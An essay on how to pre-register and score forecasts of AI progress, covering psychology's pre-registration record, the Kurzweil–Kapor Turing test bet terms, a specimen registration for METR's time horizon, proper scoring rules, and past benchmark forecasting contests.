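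The remaining test, which comes from Popper and Lakatos, is whether the new definition makes a prediction that could fail. Epoch's update recommended fourfold to fivefold a year as a baseline for future growth, so compute figures after May 2024 can count for or against it. A fair test would use only the growth since then. Epoch's current estimate of fivefold agrees with the baseline, but it is an average since 2020, and Epoch had already seen more than half of those years when it set the baseline. If compute had grown fivefold a year until May 2024 and only threefold a year since, the average would still be about 4.1-fold, inside Epoch's current interval.

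## How to fix a trend's definition in advance

Epoch would have had a cleaner test of its baseline if, in 2024, it had published a rule specifying which later data would count. Scientists call this pre-registration, which means publishing a dated, fixed definition and analysis plan before seeing the data. Psychologists have used it widely enough to learn where such plans fail.

### What psychologists learned

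In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% success rate is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists tested. If their tests detected 80% of true effects and wrongly supported 5% of false hypotheses, only 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. On the same assumptions, a 44% success rate means about half the hypotheses were true.

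It's unclear how much of the difference came from having a written plan. A registered report also guarantees publication, so researchers have less reason to hide a negative result, and they may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. Ordinary pre-registration doesn't include review or guarantee publication. Comparisons with unregistered research have produced mixed evidence on whether pre-registration lowers the share of positive results.

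Researchers also often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the articles that earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Of their 38 plans, 11 were unusable, four because nobody could tell which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that they didn't fully disclose. Undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding data (12), which are the closest equivalent to a frontier rule.

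Identifying a deviation took judgement too. The Association for Psychological Science's *A solution to psychology's reproducibility problem just failed its first test* describes an early version of the study, in which the team judged that all 27 studies had deviated. The team dropped two of its eight criteria because of inconsistent interpretations, and changed some verdicts after hearing from the original researchers. It disclosed these changes and said that it hadn't pre-registered its own study.

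Larger samples show similar problems. Stewart, de Oliveira and colleagues, in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, assessed 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 plans with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed a hypothesis's direction. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that in research on brain recordings, the criteria in published papers matched only 60% of what researchers had registered. Clayson, one of the researchers behind that figure, blames lack of time more than dishonesty.

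A registered plan is useful even when researchers depart from it, because readers can compare the plan with what the researchers did. Registration has the same benefit in forecasting, but it offers less protection because the forecaster has already seen the years that suggested the trend, whereas a psychologist can register a study before any data exist. Only data from after the registration can test the forecaster's claim. A trend may also produce only one data point a year, while an experiment has dozens of participants.

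Unlike psychologists, who decide how to run their own experiments, forecasters depend on other people's measurements. METR or Epoch can change a metric without asking the people who have made forecasts about it. A registered forecast should therefore include rules for what happens if the metric changes. It should also list the forecaster's other registered forecasts, so that readers can see the failures as well as the successes.

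### The Turing test bet

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor has unusually detailed terms. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a Turing test before the end of 2029. In a Turing test, judges hold text conversations with people and a computer and try to identify the computer. Under the rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours each. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank for humanness equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

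These terms helped in 2014, when people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil would have gained from a looser definition, but he rejected the claim and expected many more dubious ones, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He was stricter with $20,000 at stake and a rival who had agreed to the same rules than when he graded the predictions in his own book.

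Several clauses remain open to dispute. A test session must include at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. A computer with a 30% chance of passing each of three independent trials would pass at least one 66% of the time, a majority 22% of the time, and all three 3% of the time. Kurzweil can also call for sessions before 2029, which gives him more chances to win.

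A committee chooses the judges "using its best judgment". People who study chatbots for a living would be much harder to fool than people who rarely use them, so the choice of judges could decide the bet. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on the committee, and those two members choose the third, who may have the deciding vote.

The two men can change the rules if they find them inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. Checking whether two rules contradict each other is fairly easy, but either side could call an inconvenient rule unfair. Both must agree to a change, which guards against this, but the committee decides if either man is unavailable.

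The definition of a human has also become awkward. Judges must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through "the use of an external computer". Read literally, this could exclude anyone who uses AI at work. A sensible committee would apply the restriction only to help during the test, but that limit isn't clear from the rules.

The rules also don't cover what happens if nobody builds a suitable contestant. Developers generally train chatbots to admit that they are AI, but a contestant would have to pretend to have a human life. On Manifold's prediction market page *AGI When?*, one commenter argued that nobody would train an AI to lie that well, so Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules. Another thought one of the bettors would most likely concede without any test, and expected chaos on prediction markets if that happened.

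Markets on the same bet could reach different results. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* depends only on whom the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces as the winner. If Kapor conceded and the foundation announced Kurzweil as the winner, the answer would be yes. On Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asks in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* whether an AI will complete the test, and a concession wouldn't show that one had.

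The title of the Metaculus question has changed too. Its web address still has the older phrase "by 2029", which could mean before 2029 begins. The new wording, "before 2030", matches the bet's deadline and removes a year of ambiguity. Metaculus discourages changes to open questions, but this one brings the title closer to the terms forecasters were supposed to be judging.

A bet lasting 27 years also needs a resolver that will still exist at the end. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* criticises Long Bets, the registry that holds this bet, because it never really caught on and its website was effectively unusable for several years, and recommends winding it down. The rules give the Long Now Foundation several duties, including filling empty committee seats, but name no substitute for the foundation.

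### A bet that allows for revisions

Terms are easier to write when a government agency supplies the data. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people staked $60,000 against $240,000 that, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per capita will have grown by at least 15% within a year. The terms specify the exact data series and require each quarter to be compared with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If GDP per capita fell from 100 to 85 and recovered to 98 a year later, it would have grown by 15.3% but would still be 2% below its peak.

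The first official release to show a qualifying quarter settles the bet, even if the figure is later revised. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the agency's third estimate. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

The weak point is that the parties haven't named the arbiter, who will settle the outcome if the agency abandons the series or the result is ambiguous. By the time they need an arbiter, each side may know which candidates favour its interpretation.

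### Predictions for models nobody had released

Researchers can register a formula as well as a bet. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that models' scores on common benchmarks tend to rise together. Three measures combining these scores captured about 97% of the variation among 77 models. They used these measures to predict scores on other tasks, fitting S-shaped curves to weaker models and testing the curves on stronger ones.

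"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance", published in May 2024, presents its fitted formulas as predictions for future models and includes a promise to report on them after four months. Anyone could apply the formulas. One uses seven other test scores to predict what share of school mathematics problems a model will solve when it reasons step by step. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, it predicts 60%.

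By 1 September the team had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any used to fit the curves. The predictions held up on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The team called its predictions for mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning "a bit off", but they were still more accurate than predictions based on training compute.

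This was a real test, and the team reported its weaker result along with the good ones. But the team registered the formulas without a failure threshold, so readers can't tell how large an error would have counted as a failure. The formulas also predict one score from others, which is easier than predicting when a model will first reach that score.

Ruan and colleagues also label their results on three newer benchmarks as pre-registered predictions. They chose those benchmarks and fitted new curves to them after the original registration, so these results are ordinary tests on data left out of the fitting. They had already fixed a minor issue in July that slightly changed their numbers, as their public change log records. The May version contains the original predictions.

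### What "analogous" leaves open

In late 2025 Nikola, who works at METR, informally polled colleagues about the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. Twelve respondents gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Both estimates assumed that METR would still report "something analogous to today's time horizon metric". The respondents gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

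Few forecasters estimate the chance that their question will become unanswerable, and here that chance makes a large difference. Multiplying the averages gives roughly a 41% chance that METR would report an analogous horizon above 16 hours, and a 17% chance that it would report one above 32 hours.

The word "analogous" makes the outcome hard to judge. If the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra means a horizon of 40 hours, the result passes both thresholds, but it comes from the new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used. Someone who requires only the same unit and success rate would accept it, while someone who also requires the same tasks would have to use version 1.1. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that version unreliable, so they couldn't settle either question with confidence.

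METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that updating the tasks highlighted how important it is to define the range of tasks the horizon is meant to describe. METR had spread its principles for choosing tasks across a paper, a call for task submissions and a blog post. A forecaster outside METR can't fix that, but can state which version of the time horizon a forecast refers to.

### A specimen registration

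The following registration covers METR's time horizon for one year. The resolvers are invented and the probabilities are illustrative. The registration concerns growth rather than a particular horizon because ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons.

| Item | Registered terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | The longest time horizon will double about every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year |
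| Metric and version | METR's 50% time horizon, on the tasks METR introduced on 20 November 2026 |
| Frontier rule | Only the publicly released model with the longest horizon on each of the two dates below counts |
| Dating rule | A model's date is the day its developer first offers it to the general public |
| Start and end | 1 December 2026 and 30 November 2027 |
| Fit | METR's published curve for each model gives its horizon. Growth is the record on the end date divided by the record on the start date, with no trend line |
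| Data vintage | Both records come from METR's data as it stands on 31 January 2028. An archived copy from 5 December 2026 shows what the forecaster knew |
| Predicted distribution | Less than twofold growth: 3%. Two to four: 12%. Four to eight: 35%. Eight to 16: 35%. Sixteen to 32: 12%. More than 32: 3% |
| Failure threshold | The claim fails if growth is less than fourfold or more than 16-fold, meaning a doubling time longer than six months or shorter than three |
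| Resolver | Maria Lindqvist, a statistician with no stake in the result, or Samuel Adeyemi if she is unavailable. The resolver publishes the verdict and calculation by 29 February 2028 |
| Archive | A read-only, time-stamped copy on the Open Science Framework, a public research registry, and a second copy in the Internet Archive |
| Other forecasts | A list of every other forecast about AI progress that the forecaster has registered |

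By these probabilities, the claim has a 30% chance of failing. It has an upper limit as well as a lower one because much faster growth would also show that the forecast rate was wrong. Readers learn more from a probability for each range than from the claim alone, as they did from Cotra's percentiles for her January forecast.

Dividing one record by another makes the result depend on two noisy estimates. Fitting a line through all the year's record-setting models would make the result less sensitive to either estimate, but if progress stopped, there would be no new records to fit. With division, a year without progress gives a ratio of one, and the claim fails. Taking both records from the same version of the data also prevents a model that METR tests late from looking like new progress.

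The archive clause satisfies the requirements a plan had to meet before Claesen and colleagues would assess it. The plan had to be a permanent, public, read-only document with a timestamp, held by a third party, and it had to be clear which version was final.

### When the test changes

Forecasters most often leave out what will happen if the test itself changes. The specimen adds these rules:

| Event | Registered rule |
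|---|---|
| The test saturates | If METR considers measurements above some limit unreliable, a longer horizon counts as "at least" that limit. The resolver rules out only the growth ranges that this excludes |
| METR corrects an error | Corrections published by 31 January 2028 apply to both records, and later ones don't reopen the result. A change is a correction only if METR identifies a mistake in the old data or calculation |
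| METR replaces the test | The November 2026 version decides the result if METR still uses it for the leading models. Otherwise the resolver splices the versions by the rule below |
| METR discontinues the test | If METR publishes no horizons for models released after 31 May 2027, the forecast is unresolved and stays on record. The forecaster gives this a 15% chance, and the growth probabilities apply only if it doesn't happen |

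Suppose the starting record is 40 hours and METR considers measurements above 320 hours unreliable. A model that passes that limit shows at least eightfold growth, even if the exact figure is unknown. Cancelling the forecast at that point would bias the results in favor of forecasts of slow growth, because it would discard the strongest evidence against them whenever rapid progress saturated the test.

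The correction rule would cover the mistaken penalty term that METR removed in March 2026. Switching to one of the other reasonable curves in the same note would instead count as a new version, and the splicing rule would apply.

To splice two versions, the resolver takes the models that METR has measured on both and fits a line:

log2(new horizon) = a + b × log2(old horizon)

Then n doublings on the new version count as n/b doublings on the old one. If b is 1, the two versions give the same growth rate, even if all the horizons are longer on one of them.

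METR's change from version 1.0 to 1.1 shows why the rule must also specify which models to use. For the six models whose old and new horizons were given earlier, b is about 1.26, so five doublings on the new version would count as about four on the old. Without the two GPT-4 models, b falls to 1.02, and the two versions show almost the same growth. Those two models had horizons of under ten minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found human time a poor guide to difficulty. The specimen therefore uses only models with horizons of at least a quarter of the starting record, and requires at least five of them. If fewer than five qualify, the resolver reports growth on each version separately and leaves the forecast unresolved.

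### Objections to fixing the definition

A forecaster can follow every clause of a registered definition and still measure the wrong thing. A growth forecast treats every doubling of the horizon as equal, but Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings were much harder than others. They recommend reading horizons alongside charts that show how well the time a task takes people predicts an AI model's success at it, especially as tests add longer tasks. A registration can require the resolver to publish these charts with the verdict, so that readers can see whether the metric still works while the verdict stays the same.

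The metric may also miss important kinds of work. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A forecaster who cares about AI research could register a second claim about the share of AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff consider useful. That share was zero in November 2026. The measure depends on human judgement, so the claim would have to specify who judges the designs and whether the judges know which came from an AI.

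Developers may also optimise for a well-known metric, so that scores rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. METR's famous chart already gives developers a reason to do this. One forecaster's registration adds little to that incentive, but a prominent public target might add more. Registering a second test with tasks that developers can't see would help show whether gains on the first test carry over to unseen tasks.

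Using several metrics helps only if the forecaster also registers how to combine them. With the 90% and 10% chances of success used earlier, success on at least one of three independent metrics is only 3.7 times as likely with skill as with luck. Requiring success on at least two raises that ratio to almost 35. AI metrics tend to rise together, so the real advantage would be smaller, but requiring a majority is still much more demanding than accepting any success.

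Definitions also become outdated, so a forecaster can register a rule for replacing them. They might move to METR's next version once the upper end of the 95% interval exceeds four times the central estimate for two record-setting models in a row. Claude Opus 4.6 would have counted as the first of the two, since the upper end of its interval was 5.5 times its central estimate. The forecaster would still score the old claim on the old version up to the switch, and would publish new probabilities before METR reported any results on the new version.

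No rule for changing a metric can anticipate everything, so a forecaster will sometimes have good reason to depart from the plan. In one study from Claesen's sample, the researchers excluded four participants who had clearly ignored the instructions, although their plan had no rule for such cases. They disclosed the change and reported that including those four did not change the results. A forecaster can likewise publish the verdict under the registered terms first, then the revised one and the reason for the change.

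## How to score a trend forecast

People usually report the result of a trend forecast as "the trend held" or "it didn't", which discards most of the information in the forecast. The specimen registration fails if growth is more than 16-fold, so 17-fold and 100-fold growth would count as the same failure. Yet the forecaster gave the range containing 17-fold four times the probability of the range containing 100-fold. A forecaster can also make "held" almost certain by choosing a wide tolerance. A score based on the stated probabilities avoids both problems.

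### The Brier and logarithmic scores

If a forecaster gives an event the probability q, the two most common scores are

Brier score = (1 − q)² if the event happens, q² if it doesn't

log score = ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

A perfect forecast scores zero on both the Brier score and the log score. Errors raise the Brier score and lower the log score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) credits Brier (1950) and Good (1952) with the pioneering work on such scores. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Some writers flip the signs, so readers should check whether high or low is better.

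Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives a worse score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The last column of the table shows a naive rule that awards the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

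| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (low is good) | Expected log score (high is good) | Expected naive score (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

The naive rule sounds fair, but it rewards a forecaster who is 70% sure for claiming certainty. The other two are best at 70%.

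The Brier score and the log score differ mainly in how they treat small probabilities. The log score is more sensitive to them, as the course notes *Scoring Rules* point out. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The log score therefore suits trend forecasts, where the serious mistakes often involve outcomes that the forecaster had all but ruled out.

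### Why growing quantities need a logarithmic scale

A forecast of a time horizon or a price covers a range of values, so its log score is the logarithm of its probability density at the actual result. The forecaster first has to choose the shape of the distribution. A bell curve on a linear scale is a poor choice for a quantity that grows exponentially. For example, a curve centred on 18 hours with a standard deviation of 18 hours gives a 16% chance of a horizon below zero.

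Measuring error in plain units such as minutes or hours also distorts it, as happened when Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve in minutes. If the forecast is 20 hours, results of 5 and 80 hours are each two doublings away, but the squared error for 80 hours is 16 times as large. Measuring in doublings treats the two misses equally.

Converting two finished forecasts from hours to doublings changes both their log scores by the same amount, so it can't change which one scores better.

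### When the choice of test decides the winner

Suppose two forecasters start from a time horizon of 5 hours and predict the horizon 13 months later. One expects it to double every seven months, which gives about 18 hours, and the other every four months, which gives about 48. Both use a normal distribution in log2 hours with a standard deviation of 1, so each gives roughly a 68% chance that the result will be within a factor of two of their central figure. The log score is then

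−0.919 − ½ (log2 result − log2 central figure)²

By the end of the 13 months, the testers have introduced a new set of tasks but still run the old one. The best model has a horizon of 32 hours on the new set and 20 hours on the old one.

| Test | Result | Slow forecast (18 hours) | Fast forecast (48 hours) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 32 hours | −1.256 | −1.082 | Fast, by about 0.17 |
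| Old | 20 hours | −0.929 | −1.700 | Slow, by about 0.77 |

The two forecasts score equally at about 29 hours, and one test's result is above that while the other's is below. The difference between the forecasts' log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Converted to that ratio, the new test result favours the fast forecast by only 1.2 to 1, while the old one favours the slow forecast by 2.2 to 1. Someone who reported only the new result could truthfully say that the fast forecast scored better.

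The forecaster can use a registered rule to decide which test gives the official score, but should publish both scores. Adding them together would count the same progress twice, because both tests measure the same models.

If METR releases an updated test suite, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* resolves on that suite, provided it is a clear successor "with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". Under this rule, the dispute in the invented example would be entirely about whether 20 and 32 hours are close enough to count as comparable.

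The example also shows how vagueness can lower a score. A forecaster who tripled the standard deviation to 3 would score −2.02 even if the result exactly matched the central figure, which is worse than either forecast did on either test.

### A baseline to beat

A log score of −1.08 means little unless it is compared with the score of another forecast of the same quantity. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) proposes a simple benchmark forecast in which the past rate continues. If the past rate in the invented example was seven months, the slow forecast is the baseline, and the fast forecast scored 0.17 higher on one test and 0.77 lower on the other.

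This baseline can be hard to beat. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The baseline also needs to be a probability distribution, because a single number can't be given a log score. The distribution's width should be based on how large the errors of similar extrapolations have been.

Researchers measure forecast errors by hindcasting, which means fitting a trend using only data from before some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They tested six formulas, including a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which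 cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially too, which makes each formula imply the other. A formula combining them fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the final comparison. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

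Errors grew steadily with the forecast period. Nagy and colleagues took the absolute error on a logarithmic scale and found that its square root rose by about 0.025 a year. Using data to 2009, they expected solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a factor of two (3 to 12 cents), and 2 cents in 2030, within a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They fitted each forecast to only the five latest yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared error grew roughly in proportion to

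τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the second from not knowing the true rate. With m = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for twenty, so the typical error, which is the square root, grows about ninefold. With 16 years of changes, the twenty-year figure falls from 100 to 45.

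Actual squared errors were about twice what a pure random walk predicts, because a surprise in one year tended to continue into the next. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this, and the predicted errors then matched the real ones well. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, but the data were sparse.

These results probably make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide which ones were improving, which nobody could have done at the time of the forecast. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, though they report that dropping various datasets made little difference to the basic results. Nagy and colleagues required each technology to keep the same functional unit, so their error rates apply to trends whose metric did not change. A forecast for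 AI benchmarks, where the test changes every year or two, should have a wider distribution.

### Forecasts that fail together

Twenty successful forecasts look like strong evidence, but they may have succeeded for the same reason. If the errors of n forecasts all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. For twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9.

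Errors in technology forecasts may be strongly correlated. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law overestimated progress, Wright's law usually did too, and by a similar amount. Hindcasts made a year apart share most of their data, so Farmer and Lafond couldn't treat their 6,391 forecasts as separate tests. Instead, they simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same overlaps to see how large the errors would be by chance alone.

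Even with a proper score and separate questions, a small lead can be due to chance. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question. Scores varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

### Steinhardt's contest

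In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on the platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters had to give probability distributions. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that they did badly on the two best-known benchmarks. They predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. The same contest produced the MMLU forecast of 57.1%, which Chinchilla had beaten with a score of about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions.

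Percentage scores can't exceed 100%, so it is better to compare forecasts with results using odds than raw scores. The odds of a correct answer on MATH were seven times what the forecasters expected, compared with 1.6 times on MMLU. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition test and somewhat slower on a test of images altered to fool a classifier, but the forecasters had allowed for both results.

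The questions named the test and the date, which left little room to reinterpret them. But the result depended heavily on the exact date. Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. When a forecast covers several dates, as this one did, its score depends less on this kind of timing.

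Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the actual result. He didn't think removing the limit would have helped much for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid a separate forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without the limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

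Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he found that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. He ranked himself level with Metaculus and ahead of the AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) who took part in a separate 2022 tournament.

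That ranking is weak evidence, as he partly acknowledges, because it rests on two questions. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus's forecasts for 2024 instead of with results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions, not all of them about AI, that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

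Even with MATH, commenters disagreed about whether one result should count in later rounds. A version of GPT-4 that could run code had scored 84.3% after the 2023 deadline. One commenter objected that a computer can solve many of the problems by trying a thousand possible answers, so the score would no longer measure problem-solving.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts of AI benchmarks have mostly been too low, though by less than in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes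 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Comparing the experts' forecast with a baseline extrapolation helps explain why it missed. A time horizon that starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every seven months reaches 3.4 hours at the end of the year, which matches the experts' median. If it doubles every 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023, it reaches 5.8 hours. Those rates describe the 50% horizon, so the comparison assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast. If it does, the experts would have done better by extrapolating the more recent trend.

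An earlier survey in the same series, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, had a similar result. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. But the test's problems change regularly, and the institute warned that scores on later sets may be lower.

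The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 lets us check calibration, which is whether events happen as often as the forecasters' probabilities imply. Participants could add 80% intervals, which should contain the result about 80% of the time if they are well calibrated. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the intervals contained the result 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, averaging 81%, but only 58% of the time on AI companies' revenue. The benchmark average is very close to 80%, but the hundreds of intervals amount to only a few independent tests, because everyone answering a question faced the same outcome and scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together.

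The measurements for two of those benchmarks also changed during the forecast period. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025. On FrontierMath, the starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own testing of its o3 model, while the final score came from Epoch, whose highest figure for o3 was 18.7%. If both scores had come from Epoch, the year's measured progress would have been larger.

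In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, and that his own forecasts had also been too slow. He judged AI company leaders, the main exception, only a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. But if a quantity doubles every four months, a value reached a year late means the forecast was eight times too high, which a log score would penalize heavily unless the forecast was very wide.

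### Rules for grading oneself

Most trend forecasters still grade themselves, and Cotra's grading of her 2026 forecasts illustrates both the method and its limits. In January she named ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the first five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she printed all ten in their original wording, gave the status of each in August and marked the unclear cases. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

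One of the tasks given a 20% chance was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. AI had by then proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people told her that it couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She called the prediction ambiguous, though beaten "in spirit". A 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so the verdict on this task changes the average of the ten forecasts by 0.06. For comparison, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect an average of 0.16.

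Outside graders should make such decisions, preferably without knowing who made the forecast. Volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions far lower marks than he did, but they knew the predictions were his. A forecaster can hide the author by removing names and mixing in other people's forecasts from the same year. Those forecasts also supply the comparison group that the volunteers lacked. Using AI graders doesn't remove the need for these precautions. Cotra used two AI models as assistants, and they gave different answers on whether AI had already organised a child's birthday party, with one answering that it had probably happened but nobody had documented it.

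The list has to include every forecast the person made for the period, with the withdrawn and unresolvable ones marked. Each forecast should appear in its original wording, with any interpretation written separately, so that graders can reject the interpretation and still grade the forecast.

Grades will sometimes change as data improve or testers replace a benchmark. The forecaster should then publish the new grade beside the first one, with the date and the reason, as the AI Futures Project did with its grade for *AI 2027*.
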